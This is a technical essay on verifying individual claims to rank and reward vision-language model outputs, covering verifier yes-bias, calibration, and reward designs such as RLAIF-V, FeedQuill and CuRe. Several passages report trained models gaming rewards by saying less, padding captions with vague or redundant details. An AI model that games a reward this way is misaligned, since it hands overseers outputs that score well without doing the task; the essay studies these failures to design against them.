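Checking both responses in a pair with the same verifier doesn't cancel out its bias toward "yes". True claims should get a "yes" anyway, so the extra "yes" answers mostly benefit the response with more errors. Suppose a verifier catches a quarter of false claims, roughly the NaturalBench figure, and its misses are independent. All three errors in Response B would then pass 42% of the time (0.75³). If the verifier also accepted every true claim, B would tie with the flawless Response A in those cases, and the two would form no preference pair.

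### Where the bias comes from

Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the tendency to answer "yes" to the training data. Most yes/no questions in the data used to teach LLaVA-1.5 to follow instructions have the answer "yes", so guessing "yes" is usually correct.

Chan and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs the parts of its input against each other. Earlier studies found that the tokens before the image, such as the start marker and the standard system message, often receive over 70% of the attention while carrying little information. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, the researchers moved all the attention from those tokens to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had. The share of "yes" answers on Winoground fell from 95.4% to 75.4%. The share was still 94.8% when they removed that attention without reassigning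 it, and 94.6% when they doubled the attention to the image.

On HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions, charts and similar images, moving attention to the question alone worked better than moving it to the image alone, so too little attention to the image is not the model's only problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that the late layers rely by default on a coarse summary of the input, and that the model falls back on "yes" when the summary lacks the detail needed to decide. A coarse summary of the invented photograph would contain two men, a grey coat and an umbrella, which is enough to make the false claim look right.

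The two explanations are compatible, since training could have produced both the habit of agreeing and the pattern of attention. The evidence for the second explanation comes mainly from one family of models.

### Ways to correct it

By the same calculation as before, moving the attention raises the share of false Winoground captions the model catches from 8.0% to 32.5%, but lowers the share of true ones it accepts from 98.8% to 83.3%. The altered model is also worse at recognising things like landmarks and artworks, where a coarse impression is often enough. On MME, a benchmark with many such questions, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%.

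Training can also change the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. Wadhawan and colleagues took correct responses, had GPT-4o insert a specific error into each while keeping the style and length, and trained models with DPO to prefer the originals. Their yes/no questions had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The trained models went past an even split and answered "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, most clearly LLaVA-1.5 13B. The researchers attribute the change to better perception. However, LLaVA-1.5 13B's NaturalBench score rose only from 14.9 to 18.2, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's only from 32.0 to 32.8, so some of the change may be a new habit of answering "no" by default. A verifier that leans towards "no" would wrongly reject true claims.

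An easier remedy is to keep the model unchanged and require a margin between *p<sub>yes</sub>* and *p<sub>no</sub>*, as CapMAS does, instead of accepting a claim whenever *p<sub>yes</sub>* is at least as large as *p<sub>no</sub>*. This works only if, among claims that get a "yes", the false ones tend to have a lower *p<sub>yes</sub>* than the true ones. A single margin is also hard to choose because the bias is so uneven. A margin that suits questions about objects would be far too small for claims about who holds what, and one large enough for those would reject many true claims about objects. Separate thresholds for each type of claim would be better, but RLAIF-V's splitter does not label its claims by type.

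Another option is to ask the opposite question as well. For the umbrella claim, the verifier would also answer "Does the man in the red jacket hold a black umbrella?" Only one of the men holds it, so two "yes" answers reveal that the verifier is agreeing with whatever it gets. The probabilities may still show which claim it finds more plausible. Write the strength of a "yes" as the log of *p<sub>yes</sub>*/*p<sub>no</sub>*, and suppose it is the sum of the evidence *e* from the image and a constant bias *b*:

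(*e<sub>grey</sub>* + *b*) − (*e<sub>red</sub>* + *b*) = *e<sub>grey</sub>* − *e<sub>red</sub>*

The bias cancels out. In a made-up example, *p<sub>yes</sub>* is 0.81 for the grey coat and 0.93 for the red jacket, and *p<sub>no</sub>* is the remainder in each case. RLAIF-V's rule accepts both claims, while the comparison favours the red jacket, so it rejects the claim in Response B.

The closest test of this idea is how often Chan and colleagues' model answered both questions in a pair correctly. On Winoground, it did so for 7.4% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Asking opposite questions would have exposed the bias in most pairs, but we can't tell from this figure whether comparing the probabilities would have picked the right caption. The method also needs a claim with a real opposite, such as one about left and right. "The coat is grey" has no single opposite, because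 the coat could be any other colour.

### Thresholds set from labelled claims

So far the margin has been a guess, but conformal methods set it from labelled examples and provide a statistical guarantee. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a conformal method to remove doubtful claims from a response before the user reads it.

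Four models described 500 photographs, the descriptions were split into claims, and GPT-4o labeled each claim as correct or wrong. Each claim also received a score for how well it fits the image. In the main results, CLIP, a model that measures the similarity of a text and a picture, provided this score, but the method works with any score, including one based on *p<sub>yes</sub>* and *p<sub>no</sub>*.

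With no errors allowed in the filtered response, the calibration goes as follows:

1. For each of 400 labelled responses, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This is the score of the most convincing false claim in that response.
2. Sort the 400 thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the acceptable failure rate α, and take the threshold at position (400 + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For α = 10%, this is the 361st.
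4. In new responses, keep only the claims that score above it.

If the new responses come from the same source as the labelled ones, at least 90% of them will contain no false claim after filtering. This holds even if the score is poor, but the filter will then remove more claims.

Before filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's responses contained an error. The filter met its 90% target and removed 95.3% of the false claims, but its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of removed claims that were false, was only 0.504. The 95.3% and the F1 score together imply that about 34% of the removed claims were false. Li and colleagues also tried removing a tenth of the claims at random, and the results imply that about 33% of all claims were false to begin with. The filter was therefore hardly better than chance at choosing what to remove, and it met its target by removing around nine tenths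 of all claims. The same calculation gives similar results for the other three models.

The score has this weakness at a very strict setting, so it is little reason to reject calibration in general. A pipeline that ranks responses doesn't need to be so strict, because it doesn't delete anything. For example, it could set the threshold so that the verifier rejects at most 5% of true claims in a labelled sample.

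The guarantee would still have three limits. It is only as good as the labels, so the calibration misses any error that GPT-4o misses. It holds only on average, so a threshold could do very well on simple scenes and badly on crowded ones. It also assumes that new responses resemble the labelled ones, but RLAIF-V changes the policy model after every round, so a careful user would label new claims each time.

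### When a model checks its own claims

In RLAIF-V, OmniLMM 12B was trained on its own verdicts, which raises the question of whether a model can find errors it has just written. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe 500 photographs and used the dataset's object labels to find the objects it had invented. They then asked the same model about each one, in the form "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted the object from the description if the answer was "no". The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

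In one example, the model described a clock on the wall but answered "no" when asked whether there was one. When the model writes a description, each word depends on the words before it, so after a sofa, a lamp and a bookshelf, a clock is a likely next item whether or not the picture has one. The separate question leaves out that earlier text and names a single object, so the model only has to recognise whether it is there.

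Such a check still misses many errors, since in these figures the model rejected only somewhat more than a third of its hallucinated claims and confirmed the rest. Some errors come from the image encoder rather than from the text already written. If the encoder turns a round mirror into vectors that resemble those of a clock, the model will identify a clock both when it writes the description and when it answers the question. A different verifier might have an encoder that separates the two, although models trained on similar data can share such mistakes. Yes-bias adds to the missed errors by turning doubtful cases into confirmations.

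Chen and colleagues also asked only about objects they already knew to be invented, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have scored perfectly. The figures do not show how many real objects the model would have denied.

Their training method, OSCAR, also has the model check its own sentences, but asks whether each sentence mentions objects that are *not* in the image. The reward is the probability of "No". With this question, a model biased towards "yes" flags too many sentences instead of too few. OSCAR also searches through alternative continuations and adds a second reward, which is zero if the finished description contains an object missing from the dataset's labels.

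After one round of training, the self-check alone reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with invented objects from 49.0% to 46.7%. The search and the label-based reward, without the self-check, reduced it to 44.0%, and all three together reduced it to 32.0%. The self-check contributes, but the best result depends on human-made labels. A separate baseline with the same kind of self-check and a simpler search reached 38.4%, so the benefit varies a good deal with the set-up.

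RLAIF-V's result with OmniLMM is better evidence for self-verification, since it used no such labels. In RLAIF-V's procedure, the policy model changes after each round but the verifier stays the same, so from the second round on, an earlier version of the model checks a later one. A stronger verifier still helps. In a comparison of ways to collect feedback, replacing the usual larger verifier with OmniLMM lowered people's agreement with the preference pairs from 96.7% to 90.0%. The trained model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 20.6% to 33.0% of responses.

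### How many calls a preference pair takes

Each claim needs one call to the verifier. If the policy model writes *n* responses to a prompt, each response has *m* claims on average, and *k* preference pairs remain at the end, then:

calls per pair = *n* × *m* / *k*

One pair needs at least two responses. FaithScore's annotated answers averaged 11.3 facts, so checking two of them takes about 23 calls. The CapMAS captions in *A Glance Is All You Need* averaged 29.3 claims, so checking two takes about 59 calls.

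RLAIF-V keeps at most two pairs per prompt, however many responses it checks. If we assume ten responses for illustration, each prompt would take 113 calls for shorter answers and 293 for longer ones, or about 57 and 147 per pair if two pairs are kept. Four rounds of 4,000 prompts would take between 1.8 and 4.7 million calls. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, its calls produce no pairs. Asking an opposite question for every claim would double the number of calls, and having three models vote would triple it.

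Each call takes little compute, because the verifier produces only one token and the software can process the image once and reuse the result for every question about it. A single call can also check many claims. For one of its baselines, *A Glance Is All You Need* sends the claims from all the candidate captions for an image together and gets back a list of true and false labels. This saves a lot of compute but loses part of the isolation that made the narrow question useful, because the model writes each label with the other claims and its own earlier labels in its context.

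## How claim verdicts become a ranking of responses

DPO learns from pairs of whole responses, so the pipeline has to turn its verdicts on claims into a judgment that one response is better than another. RLAIF-V gives each response the score

*S* = −*n<sub>rej</sub>*

where *n<sub>rej</sub>* is the rejection count.

Two responses to the same prompt can form a preference pair if their scores differ. Suppose five responses score 0, −1, −1, −2 and −3. They make ten pairs, nine of which are usable because only the two −1 responses tie. To reduce training costs, Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly chosen pairs per prompt, and they report little loss in performance.

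The random draw ignores how far apart the two scores are. It may pick the responses that scored 0 and −3, or those that scored −2 and −3. In the second case, DPO raises the probability of a response with two rejected claims because the other response has three.

A shorter response has fewer chances to go wrong, so preferred responses would tend to be shorter, and the model could learn brevity instead of accuracy. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues drop pairs with a very short preferred response before training, until the average difference in length is under one word. Individual pairs can still differ a lot in length if the differences balance out over the dataset. The filter also counts only words, so responses can still be full of vague sentences that the verifier never checks.

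### Count or fraction

An alternative is the rejection fraction, which is the rejected claims divided by all claims in the response. It can rank responses differently from the rejection count. Suppose the verifier rejects 2 of 10 claims in one response and 1 of 4 in another. The count ranks the shorter response higher because it has fewer rejected claims, but the fraction ranks the longer one higher because 20% of its claims were rejected, compared with 25%.

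Yu and colleagues compared the rules in experiments from the LLaVA-1.5 era:

| Measure | Rejection count | Rejection fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose order people agreed with | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Object HalBench: responses with an invented object | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that were invented | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Human evaluation: responses with any hallucination | 41.8% | 53.4% |
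| AMBER, a benchmark of yes/no questions: accuracy | 79.9% | 78.1% |

Some of this advantage may come from the measures themselves. A model that writes less does better on the share of responses with at least one error, and using the rejection count tends to make a model write less. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented depends less directly on length, and it is also much lower with the rejection count.

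People counted as agreeing with a pair if they thought the preferred response was at least as good as the other, so ties raised the agreement figures for both rules. The percentages match agreement on 29 and 25 of 30 pairs. If the sample was that small, the rules differ by only four pairs.

There are good reasons to expect the fraction to do worse, though. Easy, true claims dilute the effect of errors on it, as they did in the padded split of Response B. One mistaken verdict also moves it more when a response is short, by 25 percentage points with four claims compared with 10 points with ten claims.

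### Why counting errors rewards saying less

The rejection count has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't penalize omissions. Each added claim can lower a response's score but never raise it, however useful the claim is. "Two men stand before a wall" would score 0, the same as the full and correct Response A, and would beat a description with eleven correct claims and one mistake.

The fraction doesn't penalise extra claims that are as reliable as the rest, but it shares part of this problem because a short, safe answer also gets a perfect result. Jing and Du noticed this effect in FaithScore, the share of supported facts. InstructBLIP 13B had the highest score in their comparison, 94.1, with answers averaging 46.3 in length. Their own model scored 91.2 with an average length of 60.2. They suggest that InstructBLIP did well because its answers were short and the score ignores what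 an answer omits.

Whether training exploits this depends on the algorithm. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B in several ways and scored its captions by the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage. Before this training, the model scored 64.2. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces the ones above the group's average, lowered the score to 51.4, and a variant called DAPO lowered it to 33.3. These models had reduced their hallucinations by making fewer valid claims.

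DPO raised the score to 70.0 in the same test, which is reassuring for RLAIF-V. A likely reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it changes and can keep shortening captions to raise the reward. RLAIF-V is somewhere between the two because it collects new responses in every round.

Long and colleagues blame two things for the shortcut. The usual object labels cover too few kinds of object, so many correct mentions earn nothing. And a single reward for the whole response means that one invented object counts against everything else in it. They therefore labelled 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 images, and gave every sub-sentence its own reward:

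- a penalty if it mentions any object that is not there
- a small penalty if it mentions no object at all
- otherwise a reward for each object, with less for one already mentioned.

With this method, the caption score rose to 78.7. Coverage of the labelled objects rose from 50.5% to 69.6%, while the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. But the rewards depend only on whether objects are present, so they wouldn't penalize a caption that says the wrong man is holding the umbrella.

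Length can distort a ranking after training as well. A model trained with DPO contains an implied reward for any response *y*:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*))

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the trained model's probability for the response, π<sub>ref</sub> is that of the frozen starting model, and β is a constant. Yu and colleagues sample several responses and use this reward to choose the best. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the reward can favour short responses. In one test with 64 samples per prompt, the chosen responses were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens made them 3.9 words longer.

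With that correction, choosing among 32 samples lowered the smaller RLAIF-V model's hallucination rate in human evaluation from 44.5% to 39.7%. Choosing among 16 samples lowered the larger model's rate from 35.6% to 29.5%.

### FeedQuill: a second reward for the number of claims

Ye and colleagues object that counting incorrect statements may teach a model to avoid assertions or to make correct but irrelevant ones. FeedQuill therefore ranks responses twice, once by *c<sub>p</sub>*, the fraction of claims that the verifiers accept, and once by *c<sub>r</sub>*, the number of claims, true or not.

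Each ranking produces its own preference pairs, and each set of pairs trains its own reward model, a network that gives a response a single number. For a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected one *y*<sup>−</sup>, the training loss is

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*y*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*y*<sup>−</sup>))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trains the policy model to increase the accuracy reward plus half the richness reward. These are the outputs of the two reward models, so one more claim doesn't simply add half a point. Because the reward models are separate, a developer can change the balance between accuracy and detail without collecting new pairs.

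Ye and colleagues tested each reward alone on DeCapBench, which compares captions of 400 images with detailed reference descriptions. A caption scores high only if its claims are true and cover what the reference mentions.

| Reward used in training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| *c<sub>p</sub>* only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| *c<sub>r</sub>* only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
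| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding accuracy alone barely helps on a benchmark that penalises omissions. A reward based only on the number of claims does a lot of harm, because the claims don't have to be true. Rewarding both adds ten points for the smaller model, because extra claims then raise the reward mainly when they are correct.

DeCapBench comes from the same team and divides captions into the same kind of unit, so it might favour their method. But the 7B model shows the same pattern on LLaVA-W, a benchmark of conversations about images, scoring 65.3 untrained, 67.3 with *c<sub>p</sub>* alone, 46.2 with *c<sub>r</sub>* alone and 76.0 with both.

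Even with its reward for detail, FeedQuill lowered the share of the 7B model's captions with an invented object from 47.8% to 5.1%. Training on RLAIF-V's data lowered the share to 8.5% and raised the DeCapBench score to 28.21. This score is higher than the one achieved with *c<sub>p</sub>* alone, so RLAIF-V's ranking by errors evidently did not ruin coverage.

### FGAIF: separate rewards by type of claim

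FGAIF goes further and doesn't rank whole responses when it trains the policy model. Jing and Du train three reward models, one each for objects, attributes and relations, and each of them judges every sub-sentence. PPO applies the combined reward at the last token of the sub-sentence:

reward = −(*w<sub>obj</sub>r<sub>obj</sub>* + *w<sub>att</sub>r<sub>att</sub>* + *w<sub>rel</sub>r<sub>rel</sub>*)

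Each *r* is the output of one reward model and each *w* is a weight. In Response B, the opening sentence about two men and a brick wall should get no penalty, while the sentence that says the wrong person has the umbrella should get a penalty for a relation error, a distinction that RLAIF-V's pairs can't make.

Jing and Du removed the reward models one at a time and measured the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench:

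| Version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| All three reward models | 36% |
| Without the relation reward | 44% |
| Without the attribute reward | 45% |
| Without the object reward | 56% |
| One reward for the whole response | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 67% |

All three rewards seem to help, and the object reward helps most. But the benchmark has only 96 questions, so the relation reward accounts for about eight of them. The single-reward version removes both the division by type and the division into sub-sentences, so we can't tell from its result which matters more. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because a penalty for a bad relation is most useful when it falls on the sentence containing that relation.

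### Rewards for accuracy and coverage

FeedQuill's *c<sub>r</sub>* counts claims regardless of their importance. Three methods from 2026 instead compare the caption with a list of things it should mention. All three use GRPO or a close variant, so they need a numerical reward for each response but no preference pairs.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) splits both the model's caption and a reference caption into claims. Its precision reward is the share of the model's claims that are correct, and its recall reward is the share of the reference's claims that the model's caption covers. A third reward, for clear and fluent writing, discourages captions that read like lists.

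To count as correct, a claim must also be about something a person could point to in the picture. Without this rule, the model filled its captions with remarks about calm and harmony. Its DCScore, the metric behind DeCapBench, was then 39.2, compared with 43.3 for the untrained model and 52.0 for the full method.

The way the rewards are combined matters as well. Ordinary GRPO adds them up first and then compares the total with the group's average. A caption with precision 0.9 and recall 0.3 gets the same total as one with 0.3 and 0.9, so training treats them alike. BalCapRL first rescales each reward within the group:

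*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ

The method normalizes each reward using its mean μ and standard deviation σ across the group, then takes a weighted sum of the results. A reward that varies little between captions can therefore still influence training. With ordinary GRPO, the DCScore was only 38.0.

In the main results, the full method raised Qwen2.5-VL 3B from 43.3 to 50.8 on DCScore and from 70.0 to 75.0 on CaptionQA, which tests how well a language model can answer questions about an image from its caption alone. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, the method scored 36.6 on DCScore, compared with 34.5 for FeedQuill.

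The recall reward contributed surprisingly little to this. Without it, the 3B model still scored 51.8, against 52.0 for the full method in the same set of experiments. The limit on length mattered more. Under this limit, a caption gets no reward for good writing if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Without any limit, average caption length fell from 131 to 81 and the DCScore result fell to 39.0, even though the recall reward was still in place. An upper limit alone did no better. Much of the protection against saying less therefore came from the minimum length, which is about as simple a tool as RLAIF-V's filter.

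A poor reference can do harm. With the dataset's older captions as the reference, the model scored 46.8, worse than with no recall reward.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, avoid reference captions. Several vision-language models write questions about each image, ten on average, and a judge model tries to answer them from the caption alone. Completeness is the share it gets right. Correctness is the average score that a judge model gives the caption's own claims when it checks them against the image. The reward is

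*R* = 0.05 × completeness + 0.95 × correctness

Tang and colleagues say the weights are lopsided because hallucinations are rare. Most captions get similar correctness scores, so giving completeness more weight could obscure the small differences in correctness.

Their ablation shows the same trade-off as FeedQuill's. On images from OCRBench, a benchmark of text in pictures, training for correctness alone raised claim accuracy from 82.32 to 83.55 but lowered the share of questions answerable from the captions from 50.16 to 40.45. Training with both rewards gave 83.09 and 55.34. Across nine benchmarks, 52.8% of questions were answerable from the 2-billion-parameter model's captions, up from 50.05% before training and slightly more than the 52.26% for a model sixteen times its size. Average accuracy rose much less, from 70.19 to 70.57.

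Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, present CuRe, which extends the approach to video. They sort claims into visual categories and compare them with a reference caption from Gemini 3.0 Pro. A claim gets full credit if the video supports it and the reference includes it, half credit if the video supports it but the reference omits it, and none if the video doesn't support it. For one category, let *C* be the number of claims in the caption, *S* the number that the video supports, *M* the number that also match the reference, and *C*\* the number of claims in the reference. Then:

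- precision = (*M* + 0.5(*S* − *M*)) / *C*
- recall = (*M* + 0.5*u*) / (*C*\* + 0.5*u*)

where *u* is the smaller of *S* − *M* and *C*\* − *M*. The final reward gives precision a weight of 0.7 and recall 0.3, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length.

The limit on *u* prevents padding. Suppose a caption makes six claims, the video supports five, and three of those five match claims in a five-claim reference. Precision and recall are both 0.67. If the model adds four true but trivial details, recall stays at 0.67 and precision falls to 0.60. Gao and colleagues report that without the limit, the model learned to add correct but redundant details.

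They tested the parts of the reward on DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 |
| Precision reward only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 |
| Recall reward only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 |
| Plain precision and recall | 42.03 | 35.99 | 38.78 |
| Full CuRe reward | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 |

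The full reward gives the best F1, but recall is still lower than before reinforcement learning, so some of the accuracy again comes from captions that include less. The method also takes a lot of compute, because a model with 235 billion parameters splits, checks and matches the claims in eight captions for every video.

### How verifier errors reach the ranking

All these scores depend on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. The effect of these errors on a ranking is easiest to work out for RLAIF-V's rejection count.

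Take two responses with 12 claims each. The better one has one false claim and the worse one has three. Suppose the verifier catches 70% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. The expected rejection counts are:

- better response: 1 × 0.7 + 11 × 0.1 = 1.8
- worse response: 3 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.1 = 3.0

The real difference of two errors becomes an expected gap of 1.2. When two responses have the same number of claims, the expected gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between the catch rate and the rate of wrong rejections, which is 0.6 here.

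When responses contain different numbers of claims, wrong rejections also penalise the longer ones. A flawless response with 20 claims would have an expected count of 2.0, which is worse than the 1.8 of the 12-claim response with an error. The ranking can therefore favour short responses even if the verifier is not biased towards them.

The counts vary a lot around their averages. If all verdicts are independent, each response's count is the sum of two binomial variables, one for its false claims and one for its true claims. Comparing every possible combination of counts gives the right order 67.5% of the time, a tie 18.2% and the wrong order 14.3%. Ties produce no preference pair, so about 82.5% of the pairs that form are in the right order.

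A pipeline could increase the share of pairs in the right order by using only pairs whose counts differ by at least two. In the example, 90.0% of the remaining pairs would be in the right order, but only 47.8% of comparisons would produce a pair, down from 81.8%. The stricter rule would also tend to miss a mistake that makes only one claim false.

The verifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and this can make the ranking more or less accurate. Both responses come from the same model and describe the same image, so they often make the same claims. If the verifier wrongly rejects "Two men stand before a brick wall" in one response, it will very probably reject it in the other too, and the two mistakes cancel out. But a response's errors may all be of a kind that the verifier handles badly. If it can't tell which man is which, it may miss every error that depends on telling them apart.

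The error rates are the same throughout the table, but the rows differ in how the mistakes are related. In the second row, eight true claims appear in both responses and get the same verdict in each. In the third row, the verifier either catches all three false claims in the worse response or misses all three.

| Assumption | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Right order among pairs formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
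| All verdicts independent | 67.5% | 18.2% | 14.3% | 82.5% |
| Eight shared true claims | 75.1% | 18.7% | 6.2% | 92.4% |
| Three false claims caught or missed together | 66.1% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 76.1% |

The shared claims are another advantage of sampling both responses from one model with the same settings. They bring the result closer to the 96.7% agreement that Yu and colleagues measured, which also counts pairs that people considered equal.

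Systematic errors do more lasting damage than random ones. DPO trains on thousands of pairs, so if the wrongly ordered pairs are scattered at random, the correctly ordered ones outnumber them and the model can still learn the right preference. But if the verifier regularly accepts claims that say the wrong person is holding the umbrella, those errors don't lower a response's score in any pair, and collecting more pairs only repeats the mistake.

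## Does checking claims separately beat judging the whole response?

Splitting a response into claims and checking each one takes one verifier call per claim, while holistic judging scores the whole response in a single call. When Yu and colleagues compared the two for RLAIF-V, splitting did much better. Later comparisons have been much closer, and splitting did worse in some of them.

### RLAIF-V's own test

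Yu and colleagues changed only how the verifier scored responses. In the holistic version, a long prompt listed several criteria and the verifier wrote an overall score for helpfulness and trustworthiness. They then trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the pairs from each method.

| Measure | Before training | Holistic judging | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose order people agreed with | – | 66.7% | 96.7% |
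| Object HalBench: responses with an invented object | 54.5% | 53.1% | 20.6% |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that were invented | 27.8% | 26.2% | 10.4% |
| AMBER: accuracy | 73.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% |

Training on the holistic pairs left the model almost exactly where it started.

The 66.7% agreement may also be no better than chance. Ties count as agreement, so if people see no difference in a share *t* of the pairs, a random ranking would agree with them (1 + *t*)/2 of the time. If a third of the pairs are ties, this equals 66.7%. The real share of ties is unknown, but the training results also suggest that the holistic scores contained very little information.

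The sample was probably small. All the agreement figures for RLAIF-V and its variants are multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 pairs per method, but also 60 or 90. If there were 30, people agreed with 29 of the pairs from splitting and 20 of those from holistic judging. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 0.6% of the time. Splitting was therefore very likely better in this test, but how much better is uncertain.

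GPT-4V, a stronger judge of whole responses, did much better. People agreed with 92.3% of the pairs in VL-Feedback, a dataset of responses it rated. (A sample of 30 pairs can't produce that figure, so the sample size must have been different.) But a model trained on the same amount of VL-Feedback data still invented objects in 37.9% of its responses. One likely reason is that the dataset's responses came from a mix of models, so the two responses in a pair also differed in style.

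The test also varied more than the length of the text being judged. The holistic judge had to consider helpfulness as well as truth and write its score as a number. The claim-level verifier only answered a yes/no question, and RLAIF-V used the probabilities of its answers. A fairer comparison would ask a yes/no question about the whole response and use the probability of "yes".

### One question about the whole text

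Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed a score of this kind, called VQAScore. They designed it for text-to-image generation:

VQAScore = *P*("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '*text*'? Please answer yes or no.")

Each Winoground example has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders, and each caption fits only one of the images. On the strictest measure, a method must match both captions and both images correctly. Random guessing gets 16.7% and people get 85.5%. VQAScore got 46.0%, compared with 28.3% for a method that splits the text and uses the same question-answering model.

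Lin and colleagues blame the way the prompt is split into questions. From the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Davidsonian Scene Graph produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" The answer to both is "yes" for the correct picture, but also for one where the happy person is sitting and the angry one is on the phone. As in the loose split of Response B, each question is reasonable, but the link between each person's mood and action is lost.

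VQAScore's lead may come partly from using probabilities. The version of LLaVA-1.5 that Chan and colleagues tested answered "yes" to 95% of Winoground captions, which makes its plain answers almost useless. Yet LLaVA-1.5 gave competitive results when Lin and colleagues compared the probability of "yes" across captions, because a model can answer "yes" to both captions and still give "yes" a higher probability for the correct one. This supports asking opposite questions and comparing the probabilities, which would also work for single claims.

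Asking one yes-or-no question about whether the whole response is correct may not work for a long response. If one response has a single clear error and another has three, the correct answer is "no" for both. An accurate judge would give both a very low probability of "yes", so small, perhaps accidental differences would decide the ranking, whereas counting the errors would easily separate the two.

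Long responses would also tend to score lower even when they are correct. Suppose the judge is 97% sure of each true claim, independently of the others. Its probability that every claim is true would be 69% for a response with 12 claims and 41% for one with 29.

### Agreement with human ratings

RLAIF-V's score did poorly in a larger comparison by Ye and colleagues, who had people rate 500 captions from different models and measured how closely automatic scores followed the ratings. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates the scores to the ratings, and Kendall's τ, which depends only on how each ranks the captions.

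| Score | How it works | Pearson | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | Share of facts that are supported | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| BLEU-4 | Word sequences shared with a reference caption | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| RLAIF-V | Number of rejected claims | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT4-Eval | A model scores the whole caption | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| FLEUR | A model scores the whole caption | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DCScore | Claims checked against the image and a reference | 0.66 | 0.53 |

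Both holistic judges did better than RLAIF-V and FaithScore. RLAIF-V did barely better than BLEU-4, a measure from 2002 that doesn't use the image.

This test is harder for RLAIF-V's score than its use in the pipeline. RLAIF-V compares two responses from one model to the same prompt, which are usually similar in length and detail. Captions from different models can differ much more in how much they include. People presumably notice this difference, but the rejection count doesn't measure it.

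DCScore also splits captions, but its lead can't be credited to splitting alone because it has other advantages. It uses GPT-4o to split, match and check claims, and people wrote its reference captions. The checking prompt also lets GPT-4o accept a claim based on either the image or the reference, so GPT-4o can sometimes find the answer in the text.

DCScore also rewards completeness. Let *P* be the number of claims in the caption, *T* the number that are true, *M* the number that match the reference, and *O* the number of claims in the reference. If every matching claim is true, then:

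- precision = *T* / *P*
- recall = *T* / (*O* + *T* − *M*)

True details that the reference omits therefore count in the caption's favour. A caption with ten claims, eight of them true and five matching a ten-claim reference, has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.62. DCScore combines the two into an F1 score, calculates another for the directly descriptive claims alone, and averages them. When true details missing from the reference earned no credit, DCScore's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

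The quality of the reference mattered more. The correlation was 0.65 with references written by GPT-4o, but 0.55 with short captions in the style of COCO, an older image dataset. Even 0.55 is well above the correlation for either holistic judge, so splitting captions into claims may also help. Measuring how much it helps would require a test in which GPT-4o scores whole captions using the same references.

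### Listing the differences between two captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026) comes closer to that comparison because the same judge provides both the itemised and the holistic rewards. The judge, Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also writes a reference caption for each image.

For the itemised reward, the judge lists the differences between the model's caption and the reference, then checks each one against the image. The image may support either caption, both or neither, so the reference can be wrong too. The judge grades each error by severity, with a weight of 1 for errors of style, 1.25 for missing or incomplete details, and 1.6 for false statements.

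Let *D* be the number of differences, *E<sub>model</sub>* the total weight of the errors in the model's caption, and *E<sub>ref</sub>* the total for the reference. There are two versions of the reward:

- relative reward = ½ − ½ × (*E<sub>model</sub>* − *E<sub>ref</sub>*) / (1.6 × *D*)
- actor-only reward = 1 − *E<sub>model</sub>* / (1.6 × *D*)

If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because a perfect reward would encourage captions that contain too little detail for the judge to find any.

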